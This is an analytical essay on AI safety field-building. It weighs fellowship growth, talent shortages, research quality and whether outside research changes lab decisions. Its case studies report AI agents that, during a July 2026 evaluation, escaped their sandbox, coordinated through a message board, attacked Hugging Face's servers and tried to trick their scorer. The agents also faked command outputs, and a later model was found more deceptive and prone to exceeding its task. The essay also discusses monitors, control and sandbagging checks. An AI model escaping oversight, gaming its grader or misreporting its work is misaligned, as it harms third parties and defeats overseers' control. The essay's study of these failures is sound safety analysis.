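Competition for jobs is probably less severe than these ratios suggest. People who attend several fellowships in a row are counted more than once, and some fellows are not yet looking for a job. SPAR, a remote programme that took about 300 people in one recent round, pays no stipend and accepts part-timers. Jobs also open up when people leave, and some fellows will do useful work in universities or governments that neither headcount covers. Even so, most of the 2,000 could hardly find paid safety work within a year unless the field began to grow much faster.

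Fellows at MATS, the most selective programme, do better. Kidd puts the share of its alumni who work on AI safety at 80%, which is best treated as an upper limit on a, since many of them would have been in the field anyway. A rough estimate of a is therefore up to 0.8 for MATS and below 0.4 for research fellowships as a group. For one more place at MATS, a probably lies between those two figures.

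In 2023, MATS responded to critics who feared that it would train more researchers than there were jobs. It said that alumni had already started three teams, including Apollo Research, that hired other people. It also expected more employers and funders to appear, and argued that alumni who returned to universities or industry would still count as successes if they did more relevant work or gained skills for a later move. This last argument is weak because hardly any outcome would count against it. The new teams are better evidence, and Kidd has since estimated that about 10% of alumni have founded something. At that rate, though, each founder would have to hire nine other alumni for all the rest to be employed this way.

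### Which people are scarce

Some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants and still stay open, especially senior ones. People who agree on this disagree about the cause.

One explanation is a shortage of experienced researchers. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs the fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many had met talented juniors whom their organisations could not take on, because a senior researcher can supervise only a few people well. Organisations therefore hired people who could work almost alone from the start. They also trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a respected colleague's word, more than credentials, interviews or publications. MATS Research describes these findings as impressions, and it has an interest in the last one, since a fellowship gives employers experience of working with candidates.

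A shortage of senior people may be normal for a young field. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, an analysis of 1.5 million preprints, found that small teams of early-career researchers from different backgrounds dominate a field's early stages. If AI safety follows this pattern, part of the shortage will pass as today's junior researchers gain experience.

However, MATS's own records complicate this diagnosis. According to Kidd, it accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Most of those it rejected may not have been good enough, or MATS may have lacked the staff, offices and money to use them, in which case the field is short of organisers. Mentoring a fellow for three months is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years, so the field may have enough mentors for the fellowships but too few managers for the jobs that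 follow.

80,000 Hours puts more weight on a shortage of generalists, the people who manage staff, run programmes and keep organisations going. It reports that the field has few experienced managers and that researchers sometimes manage others only because someone has to. Unfilled vacancies are better evidence of a shortage than the figures of 2,000 research fellows and 300 others, because a field might well need seven researchers for every organiser. Training more generalists may not fill those vacancies. Most participants so far in the Pathfinder Fellowship, which Kairos runs for people who build university groups, have gone on to research.

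80,000 Hours also reports that the median technical job pays more than the median field-building job. This seems to contradict the idea that generalists are scarcest, because employers usually pay more for scarce skills. But in AI safety, donors set most organisers' salaries, while technical researchers can get offers from AI companies. The researchers' higher pay may therefore reflect competition from industry more than the needs of the field.

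Kidd thinks the main constraints are shortages of founders and training programmes. He says that researchers enjoy more status than people who build organisations, and that the cautious temperament that draws people to AI safety is uncommon among entrepreneurs. He wants the field to grow ten- to a hundredfold in eight years, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year. At 25% a year it would grow only sixfold. Growth therefore falls short of his goal, but this doesn't show that a lack of founders is the reason. Kidd admits that he has less evidence than he would like and that being a founder gives him a conflict of interest.

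Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, would also like more people to found organisations. But in his reply to Kidd he pointed out that anyone who just wants a bigger field can send people to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can employ many of them, though he thinks the results would often be bad. Neel Nanda doubted that inexperienced people should found organisations, because founders have to make hard judgements without a mentor. He struggled to think of an organisation that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Kidd replied that Nanda had little experience of mentoring when MATS took a chance on him. If Nanda is right, founders come from the same small group as supervisors, and each new organisation at first leaves fewer people to supervise juniors elsewhere.

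Grantmakers may be scarce as well. In 2025, Bergal's team gave away about $14 million for each member of its staff. If a stock-market listing of Anthropic does bring a surge of donations, the money will pay for more jobs, but without more grantmakers it will go out more slowly or with less scrutiny. People also disagree about whether funding is short. In one discussion, Kidd wrote that there was plenty, while another participant assumed there was too little.

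Records that employers and funders could easily keep would help to separate these explanations:

| If the field is short of | Records should show that |
|---|---|
| Senior researchers | Employers reject juniors whom they consider good enough, and hire more of them when a new supervisor arrives |
| Generalists | Management and operations jobs stay open longer than research jobs with similar pay |
| Founders | Funders want to back new organisations but receive too few good proposals |
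| Grantmakers | Good proposals wait for months or never get a proper review |
| Able juniors | Supervisors have free places but find the applicants too weak |

Employers may also fail to recognise good candidates. Their reliance on people they already know suggests that they find strangers hard to judge. If so, jobs would stay empty despite capable applicants, and training more people would not help. Some people interviewed by MATS Research suggested four-week work trials, which could let a programme assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. An employer could test whether it is missing good candidates by offering paid trials to a random sample of the people it had rejected on their written applications. If many of them did the work well, its selection process would be turning away capable people.

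Until someone collects such data, the ranking of shortages will be based mostly on the impressions of people who hire or run programmes. They agree that someone who can supervise is worth more to the field than another junior who needs close supervision. The value of *a* could be far below his programme's average for the junior and close to one for the supervisor, even without counting the juniors she makes useful.

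### Whether growth lowers the standard

Critics of rapid growth also fear that newcomers who do find a place will dilute the field. Newcomers learn a field's knowledge and habits from the people already in it. When a field grows by 25% a year, a fifth of its members have been there for less than a year. At the 78% annual growth that a hundredfold increase requires, the share is 44%. One commenter on Kidd's post compared this with the "Eternal September" of the early internet, when new users began to arrive faster than the old ones could teach them the customs.

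MATS took the worry seriously in 2023, particularly the risk that scholars would simply adopt their mentors' views. It required applicants to know as much as a graduate of an introductory AI safety course. Each scholar wrote a plan that named a threat and explained how the project would reduce it. Organisers housed people from different research groups together and told them to "download but don't defer". These precautions were sensible, but MATS gave no evidence that they made its scholars think more independently.

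By the time he wrote his post on founders, Kidd said he did not really understand the concern. He argued that selective programmes can keep their standards high, forums can moderate bad posts, and funders can slow growth if necessary. He also expected a larger field to do more good in total even if its average researcher was weaker. Habryka answered that filtering gets harder as more people want to get in. Applicants learn what selectors look for, and those who feel entitled to a place press for lower standards, as he thinks has happened at elite universities. Kidd said he had felt little of this pressure, and that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. Habryka was astonished. He thought it obvious that the median participant had become worse over the last few cohorts, and claimed that half of the participants could not explain by the end of the programme why AI might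 threaten human existence.

Kidd responded that the acceptance rate had dropped from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% if only applicants who completed every stage are counted. A lower rate does not show that the people admitted are better. If a programme admitted 33 of 100 applicants one year and 100 of 2,325 a few years later, its rate would fall from 33% to 4.3%, but the 67 extra participants could all be weaker than the original 33. Someone who had attended MATS's fourth and eighth programmes thought quality had gone down slightly. Another commenter suggested this was because the early cohorts could draw on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, most of whom had now already applied. Habryka thought tougher competition was part of the problem, since it gives applicants more reason to tailor themselves to the test. Kidd agreed that the acceptance rate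 did not settle the matter.

His other evidence is more direct. He said mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a standard coding test had all consistently improved, though he had no charts ready to show. The coding test allows comparison between years, but it measures only coding, and people can practise for it. Placements also depend on how many jobs employers are offering. Mentors' ratings may have risen because the mentors changed, and Habryka suspected that MATS had recruited more mentors who mainly wanted machine learning skills. Ratings by the same mentors over several years would remove this doubt. Kidd thought Habryka was basically right but called the change "a feature, not a bug", because most mentors needed these skills.

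Given that concession, both men can accept that fellows have become better at machine learning. They still differ on how well fellows understand the danger, and on how well a researcher needs to understand it. Drawing on his own experience, Kidd rejected the claim about half the fellows, but he agreed that fellows now spend more time on experiments than on reading about strategy, and said that workshops on strategy had attracted little interest. The person who had attended two programmes met some people in the later one who weren't particularly concerned about existential risk, although most were very concerned. MATS's common screening for summer 2026 had no separate score for understanding the risk, so mentors who care about it have to look for it themselves.

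A short closed-book test would settle the factual part. The participant who was in both cohorts suggested questions such as why a system trained by trial and error might come to seek power. If MATS set similar questions at the start and end of each programme, and the markers did not know which cohort they were marking, the results would show how much participants knew when they arrived and how much they learned there.

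The average score would not be enough, however. The same participant remembered more very impressive people in the earlier programme, but also more very incompetent ones. Suppose one of ten early fellows produces work worth 10 and the other nine produce work worth 1 each, for a total of 19. If everyone in a later class of ten produces work worth 1.5, the median is higher but the total is only 15. Removing the weakest applicants can therefore make a programme look better while it produces less, if the selection process also misses the rare person whose work matters most.

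The incentives of a short fellowship may add to this risk. One MATS mentor found most projects at a recent poster session shallow, and noted that fellows' careers benefit most from work that others can easily assess. He chose people for his own group who would be content to spend the whole programme thinking. Such people may soon be in greater demand, since most of the technical organisations MATS Research interviewed expected researchers who create new lines of work to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments.

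### Whether size itself slows a field down

Even if every newcomer were excellent, growth might make it harder for new ideas to replace old ones in the field. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. It defined a field's size as the number of papers published in it in a year, and compared citation patterns between small and large fields and within the same fields as they grew.

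They expected a field's large size to hold back new ideas in two ways. Readers with too many papers to read would judge each one by its relation to work they already know, so authors would tie their ideas to famous papers. New ideas would also compete with one another, and none would hold enough people's attention for long enough to spread through the field.

The citations fit this account. Chu and Evans correlated the ranking of each field's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next, where 1 means the order stayed the same and a value near 0 means one year's order did not predict the next. The correlation rose from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in fields with 100,000. They also classed a paper as disruptive if later authors tended to cite it without citing the older work it built on. About 49% of papers were disruptive in fields with 1,000 papers a year, 27% in those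 with 10,000 and 13% in those with 100,000. A paper that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to get there in small fields and less than a year in the largest, which suggests that in large fields an idea without immediate success had little chance of gaining support gradually.

Size may not be the cause, since fields also grow older as they grow larger. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans controlled for the year and for lasting differences between subjects. A tenfold increase in papers then raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Going from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would add 0.18, compared with 0.49 before the adjustment, which therefore removes well over half of the apparent effect. They acknowledge that they cannot directly rule out that fields first settle on good ideas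 and then grow because of them. The supplement also shows that the same author cites famous papers more often when the field is larger. Crowding thus affects established researchers as well as newcomers, and stricter admission to the field would not prevent it.

AI safety is probably still near the small end of this range. If it publishes about one paper a year per person working in it, it produces between 1,100 and 3,000. On a curve through Chu and Evans's figures, roughly 38% of papers would be disruptive at 3,000 a year. A tenfold expansion to 30,000 would reduce that to about 19%, and a hundredfold expansion would take the field beyond the range of their estimates. The objection therefore has little force against the field as it is, and more against Kidd's plans for it.

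This calculation treats AI safety as a separate field. But many safety researchers also publish in machine learning and need machine-learning researchers to read their work, and artificial intelligence is already one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data. If AI safety is counted as part of that subject, the crowding has already happened, and a few thousand more safety researchers would hardly change it. However, Chu and Evans could not measure small specialities within a subject, where new ideas may still get a fair hearing. AI safety researchers also discuss much of their work on forums, which citation data do not cover.

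Some ideas may spread quickly even in a crowded field. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post on the study, makes an exception for tools and breakthroughs that a small laboratory can easily check, such as deep learning. In AI safety, a better way to detect deception in a model might spread quickly because other researchers could try it within weeks, but a new theory of why models deceive would spread less easily.

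Kidd, answering a different critic, predicts the opposite about growth. He agrees that the field can fix too readily on its most prominent research programmes, but he expects this to lessen as the field gets larger and more diverse. MATS picks some mentors for variety, and the committee that chooses them includes people with divergent views. That could offset the crowding if the unusual mentors' fellows later find jobs and readers. Chu and Evans similarly recommend that scientific institutions reward fewer, deeper and more original contributions. Funders could check who is right by tracking, as the field grows, what share of citations goes to its most-cited papers and what share of new jobs goes to its largest research programmes.

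## Tracing how research is supposed to lower the risk

A person who joins the field and finds a job there lowers the risk only if the people who build or govern AI act differently because of her work. The next link in the chain is s, the chance that they use it, which advocates of field-building seldom estimate.

A lab's use of an outside idea doesn't prove that the outside research made a difference, because the lab might have had the same idea itself. If labs use the results of ten research projects in every 100, but would have produced six of those results anyway, then only four projects in 100 made a difference. If a lab would have produced the same result two years later, the researcher deserves credit for two years of its use.

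Safety research can have an effect in four main ways. A lab may adopt a technique, or a test of a model may change a decision about whether to train or release it. A finding may persuade governments or the public, and people trained in the field may hold positions where they can act. Each of these takes several steps, and the chance of success falls with each one. If there are four steps and each succeeds half the time, given that the earlier ones did, one attempt in 16 succeeds.

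Whether a lab adopts a safeguard depends largely on how much computing power and time it takes. A lab needs little persuading to add one that uses 1% of its computing power. A safeguard that delays a model by three months may lose the lab customers, so the lab will use it only if its managers accept that loss or a government imposes the same delay on its rivals. A researcher who expects neither should work on techniques that add little computation or delay. One who expects governments to act can also work on more demanding techniques, and on ways to check that every company complies.

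Most of the recent evidence comes from one episode. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, carrying out many-step tasks by themselves, and each was supposed to work alone without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found security flaws that let them communicate through a message board and get online. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that some 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack.

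### A lab adopts a technique

1. An outside researcher develops a technique that works on the most capable models. She needs access to those models, or to others that behave like them.
2. Staff at the lab learn of it and believe in it. They need evidence that it will work on their own systems.
3. Managers pay for it in computing power, staff time or delay. They have to think the added safety is worth the price.
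4. The lab applies it wherever the danger arises. Somebody has to know where that is.

Lack of access to state-of-the-art models is already an obstacle for many researchers. David Krueger, an AI researcher quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, says many feel they must work in industry to study these models. Some company employees report having little more access than academics do, but the belief that industry work is necessary could still push people towards the labs, or make those who stay outside think their work matters less.

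OpenAI had completed the first three steps for a technique that would have helped in July. Its models reason in text before they act, and automatic monitors can check this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Before the attack, OpenAI was monitoring many of its main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the trouble began. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Better research on monitoring would have made little difference here, but assigning someone to list every unmonitored system might have helped a lot.

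OpenAI now requires these monitors for all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which a model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. When the most severe kind of alert goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

It is harder to say whether the field deserves any credit for the technique. OpenAI describes the monitoring as its own investment and names no outside researcher as its source. Redwood Research is known for its work on control, the study of safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them. OpenAI's monitors resemble what such work recommends, but two groups with the same problem may well reach similar answers independently. Many of OpenAI's other changes were ordinary computer security measures that a good security firm could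 have suggested, such as isolating test machines from the internet.

The outside methods that OpenAI demonstrably uses are for measuring models. It answered an "assurance checklist" that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, devised for its evaluation of GPT-5. The July tests used ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems that outside security experts had built. Neither makes a model safer by itself, and the agents attacked Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym. There is no comparable public record of a lab adopting an outside technique that does make models safer. There may be unrecorded cases, since companies have little reason to publish where their methods came from.

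### A test changes a decision

1. Evaluators test the model before the lab decides. They need access and time.
2. The test reveals the danger if there is one. The model must not be able to cheat or hide what it can do.
3. Managers act on a bad result. They need to have settled in advance what would stop them, or to accept the cost when the time comes.
4. The danger falls as a result. The lab has to repair the fault, and a rival must not release an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

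Apollo Research was founded to test AI models for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its makers' goals while pursuing others. Its founder, Hobbhahn, joined MATS in early 2023 and concluded that this was the biggest problem. He thought nobody was developing tests for it. He recounts in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that MATS gave him time to plan the research and run experiments, and that he found his first colleagues there. His mentor, Evan Hubinger, encouraged him to start the organisation, and donors interested in AI safety supplied the initial money. This is the best-documented case of a programme producing a new team of evaluators.

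Apollo's effect on the labs is less clear. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally rewarded models partly on their chains of thought during some training runs. This is dangerous because models trained this way may learn to make their reasoning look good. OpenAI asked Apollo, Redwood and METR to review the problem and its own analysis of it, according to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on a community site. If the post is accurate, OpenAI valued Apollo's judgement. But the review came too late to change how those models were trained, and being asked to comment is weaker evidence of influence than a changed decision would be.

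METR examined GPT-5 before its release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that it was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The same review found many cases of cheating. The work was an advance in method, but because the overall result was reassuring, it does not show whether OpenAI would have held the model back after an alarming one.

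Outsiders had much closer access in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked with Greenblatt of Redwood at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days (METR's introduction, reposted by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning.

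*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had worked out how to generate an answer to any problem in ExploitGym within four hours. Many accounts of the attack had wrongly described them as looking for the answers. The agents believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. In over 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of a command, though the fakes that the investigators saw were obvious trials. The agents had no need to trick the scorer, because OpenAI's own version did not check how an agent had found its answer.

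The remedy depends on this difference. A lab can store the answers more securely if its agents are only trying to get them, but if they are trying to deceive whoever marks their work, the lab has to ask what its training rewarded and can no longer take its transcripts at face value. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says the outside assessment "informed its own analysis". It had also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check what the agents had done to its own network and to others. OpenAI would therefore have had outside help in tracing the break-in even without METR and Redwood. The field's plausible contribution is an independent account of why the agents did it, which OpenAI might otherwise have lacked.

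OpenAI's wider response probably did not depend on it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and a few days later one of OpenAI's own alerts led the company to its agents. OpenAI also limited the investigation. Greenblatt says the team studied almost nothing outside July 7–13 and could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs were adequate. The investigators took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent inquiry. He wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, required by law if necessary. The complaint is fair with regard to the repairs, since outsiders can do little to improve them if they may not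 examine them.

The clearest example of a test changing a decision came a month later. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after its own tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the task it had permission to do (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The new model was also better at finishing its work. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The company will keep refining the underlying model, so the release may only be delayed.

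OpenAI did not always stop when a test went badly. When its tests put the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, at the "Critical" level of hacking ability, it released the model with much stronger protections against harmful use (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In both cases, a test changed what the company did, but neither change has been publicly credited to an outside researcher. Apollo had been working on tests for deception for three years and may have influenced OpenAI's tests. But a company also has ordinary business reasons not to sell an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, especially after spending a summer explaining what its agents had done to someone else's servers.

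### A finding persuades governments or the public

1. Researchers find something that officials or voters can understand without training in machine learning.
2. Officials and voters believe it. They need a source whom they do not suspect of selling AI or of exaggerating its dangers.
3. Somebody has a suitable measure ready. Experts need to have worked out the details beforehand.
4. A government adopts the measure and enforces it against the companies that matter. It needs enough political support to bear the cost, including the fear of falling behind other countries.

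The attack was the main thing that persuaded people in the summer of 2026. A week after OpenAI admitted its part in it, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. He linked this to the models that had escaped their test environment, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. No field-builder caused the attack, and Hugging Face had announced it before OpenAI knew who was responsible, so the public would have learned of it even if AI safety had never become a field.

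The field may still have influenced what people concluded from the security failure, which they could have taken for an ordinary hack or a publicity stunt. METR and Redwood could give an informed account within weeks because they already employed people who study how models misbehave. But some of the persuasive evidence came from elsewhere. Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor and a vice-president at Meta, pointed to results from CyberGym and ExploitGym when she argued that agents can now find and exploit real weaknesses in software. She has spent years working where computer security and machine learning overlap, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains. Security researchers would probably have run such tests anyway.

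The field can perhaps add most by having measures ready. In July, METR proposed that companies systematically log cases of misbehaviour and investigate what in training caused the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By July 29, OpenAI had updated its first announcement of the Hugging Face incident, published on July 21, to confirm that it was working with METR and Redwood on such an assessment (OpenAI, 2026). The timing does not prove that METR's proposal led to the invitation, but it does show the value of having a practical request and qualified people available when a company is under pressure.

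Preparation for the larger task of slowing AI down is far behind. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) thought that the world lacked both the technical and the governance tools to do it deliberately. If they were right, even a government convinced that AI should be slowed down would not know what to order. Someone who designs a way to verify that two rival companies have both slowed down might do more good than someone who persuades another politician.

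### People trained in the field hold posts where they can act

1. Someone trained in the field gets a post with influence over training, release or law. The employer has to choose her over a candidate who would decide differently.
2. She keeps her concern about the risk. Her salary, her shares and her colleagues' opinions must not wear it away.
3. She learns of a dangerous decision in time. The information has to reach her.
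4. She changes the decision. She needs authority, or enough allies to make it costly to overrule her.

Gabriel Wu has taken the first of these steps. Students in Harvard's AI safety group encouraged him to apply for programmes, and he now works on alignment at OpenAI. He told Bergal that without their attention he would have been much less likely to take the course that introduced him to the field's researchers. The public doesn't know whether he has changed a decision at OpenAI, and the same is true of almost everyone in such a job.

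OpenAI's history shows why the third step matters. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security failure in early July did not know about the board. Some staff had therefore seen part of the danger more than six weeks before the attack, but the knowledge did not reach those who could have stopped the tests. Hiring more alumni of safety programmes would not have solved this unless one of them had been responsible for passing on the warning. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run.

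*Pacing the Frontier* is a test of what people in these posts will do together. The July 2026 statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, and the number soon passed 1,200. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it.

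The open letter's wording made it easy to sign. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, admired it for asking for preparations instead of an immediate slowdown, and for not describing the full extent of the danger. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools for pacing should take, and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he preferred planning to panicking. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but not that they would support using it.

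The number of signatories who came through the field's programmes is unknown. Somebody could estimate it roughly by comparing the names of 20 or so leading signatories, and perhaps many more, with Clay's 600 profiles of fellowship alumni and the programmes' own lists. This would give an upper limit on the programmes' contribution, since some alumni would have joined a lab and signed anyway. It would also miss people persuaded by a book or a friend. The non-profits' part is easier to defend, because more than a thousand worried employees at rival companies needed somebody to draft a joint statement and collect their names.

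Anthropic's record weakens the hope that concerned people in senior posts will hold a company back. In February 2026, it adopted a policy that dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Five months later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders signed the letter. The signatories argued that competition puts every company under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the same argument can justify giving up a promise to do so. Even leaders who take the danger seriously, then, may not act on it until a government makes their rivals act too. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, an older strategy post, lists "successful-but-careful AI projects" among four ways to lower the risk, and concedes that many people worried about AI think such projects do more harm than good. The dropped pledge strengthens those critics'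 argument, although nobody can say whether a less worried management would have made the pledge at all.

A company can sometimes slow down alone despite competition. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy and put its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first public case of a lab slowing a model, Astra, specifically because of its hacking ability. No pledge like Anthropic's old one forced OpenAI to do this, but it acted only after its agents had broken into another company and into OpenAI's own systems, whereas a promise to pause is meant to work before the damage happens.

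### What the labs would have done anyway

A sceptic can explain nearly all of this without crediting the AI safety field. Companies want reliable products, customers do not want agents that disobey them, and nobody wants to pay for the damage after a hack. On this view, labs would have developed monitors, honesty tests and better security anyway, and donor-funded researchers have at most saved them some money. The objection is especially strong for work that improves the product, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which started as a safety technique and became a product.

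The July attack supports the objection in one way and weakens it in another. Commercial incentives had led OpenAI to put powerful safeguards on the systems it sold, but not on the internal evaluation. When OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise the infrastructure around it, it found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, which the evaluation had lacked, could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

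Donors should therefore expect the most additional benefit from work that no customer would pay for, such as studies of risks inside a lab before release, investigations whose results may embarrass the company, and arrangements that bind several companies. They should expect less from work on making agents follow instructions, because OpenAI had strong reasons to do that in September whether or not any outsider had thought about it. Earlier outside work could still have made a lab's own effort faster or better, but anyone who claims it did should be able to name the result the lab used and say roughly how long the lab would have taken to find it alone.

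None of this gives a single number for s. A lab that asks METR to investigate an incident is very likely to use the result in some way. But the outsiders in these examples nearly all come from METR, Redwood and Apollo, so an estimate of s based on them would probably be too high for most researchers. No lab is waiting for the results of a typical fellow's project. If 100 additional researchers each completed one such project a year, and four in 100 projects changed something, they would produce four useful results a year. If only one in 1,000 did, they would produce one every ten years on average.

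A modest study could narrow the range. Researchers could draw 100 projects at random from past fellowships and ask safety staff at several labs, and officials who deal with AI, whether they had used any of them. Those who said yes would have to name the decision involved and describe what they would have done otherwise. The study would probably miss some influence, because some people would refuse to answer on grounds of confidentiality and others would forget where an idea came from, but it would still be a better way to judge the projects than the fame of three organisations.

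### Whether the research is what matters

In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Habryka claimed that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research findings. He thinks most of it comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI, what is at stake and what might reduce the danger. He also sees a large role for tools, including AI systems, that help countries, companies or politicians coordinate.

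Another commenter asked Habryka whether he simply believed that most current alignment research was useless. He does, but said this was not the reason for his view, since he thinks most work in any field is useless. He expects one more technical researcher to make little difference, though he thinks some neglected projects deserve substantial investment. He also complained that people adopt promising ideas and change their meaning to attract recruits or investment, or to fend off political attacks.

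One reply was that newcomers need to be able to do research even if their influence comes from something else, because mentors and collaborators gain little from working with people who cannot contribute, and those people then get fewer chances to advance. Habryka doubted this, asking whether such a person would really be unable to speak to policymakers or succeed as a writer. He would count it as an advantage if fewer recruits went to work at the labs as a result. The commenter who had first worried about newcomers' research ability granted that the worry applied much less to policy and communication.

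The events of 2026 fit Habryka's claim fairly well. The most visible contribution by outside researchers was an explanation of the agents' behaviour, and the employees' letter did not depend on any new technique. But this evidence is skewed in his favour, because reports and open letters are public, while a technique that a lab adopts may remain unknown outside the company. The division between research and explanation is also less sharp than he suggests. Greenblatt and his colleagues could explain the attack because they knew how to read the reasoning of hundreds of agents and recognise a faked command. Bergal also notes that direct work can attract people to the field by showing that there is something important to do.

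Understanding does not reliably lead to action, either. Anthropic's leaders understood the argument about AI risk well enough to sign a statement on it, but their company had already given up its pledge to pause. If competition stops informed people from acting, informing more of them will achieve little until somebody works out how they could all slow down together. Habryka's interest in tools for coordination suggests that he would agree with at least part of this.

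If Habryka is right, the current balance of training is badly wrong. The programmes train mostly researchers, and many judge their success partly by publications or by jobs at safety organisations and labs. A donor who accepted his view would move money towards people who can write for the public, advise governments or design agreements between rivals, and would be wary of a fellowship that mostly supplied staff to frontier labs. Even a donor who disagreed with him would have reason to change the mix, because the METR and Redwood investigation needed people who were technically strong, independent of the company and able to explain their findings to outsiders. Programmes could select for that combination now, and judge a fellow's final project partly by whether an official or a security engineer who read it could say what to do next.

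## Asking whether it is the right research, and who decides

The next link, r, is the value of the work if the people who build or govern AI use it. A lab could adopt everything a researcher produces and be no safer if the work deals with a problem that was never going to cause a catastrophe. Nobody can measure r directly, because the catastrophe that would test it has not happened. People who have thought about AI risk for a decade or more disagree sharply about it, and three of their arguments imply that r is low, or negative, for much of the field's current work.

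### Whether researchers drift towards easy problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, compares most of the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he explains how this happens with two invented newcomers. Alice works on getting a model to reveal what it knows even when the evidence people see is misleading. After a few months she understands why this is hard, realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Both behave sensibly, but the field loses the person working on the harder problem.

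This selection can be strong. Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between hard and tractable problems, and each year 80% of those working on hard problems and 20% of those working on tractable ones give up. After two years, two people still work on the hard problems and 32 on the tractable ones.

Wentworth thinks that individuals also flinch from hard problems. His third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, but she can't see where to begin and returns to something easier. She tells herself that the easier version is useful progress, or that future AI systems will solve the rest. Carol's problem is fakes that nobody can detect, unlike the obvious faked outputs that investigators saw after the July attack.

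The argument assumes that the tractable problems are mostly the wrong ones and that somebody could make progress on the hard ones. Wentworth takes the first assumption as given, refers doubters to older posts, and admits that his selection model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. One reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is people correctly choosing problems they can solve. The reviewer also noted that most work in any field is poor, so a field with many weak projects and a few good ones may be normal.

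To support the second premise, Wentworth cites physicists he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, who saw how to approach problems that defeat most newcomers. He thinks the work requires roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, and blames effective altruism's student groups for recruiting ordinary science undergraduates instead. His evidence is his own impression of one conference, and seeing how to approach a problem is far from solving it. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows.

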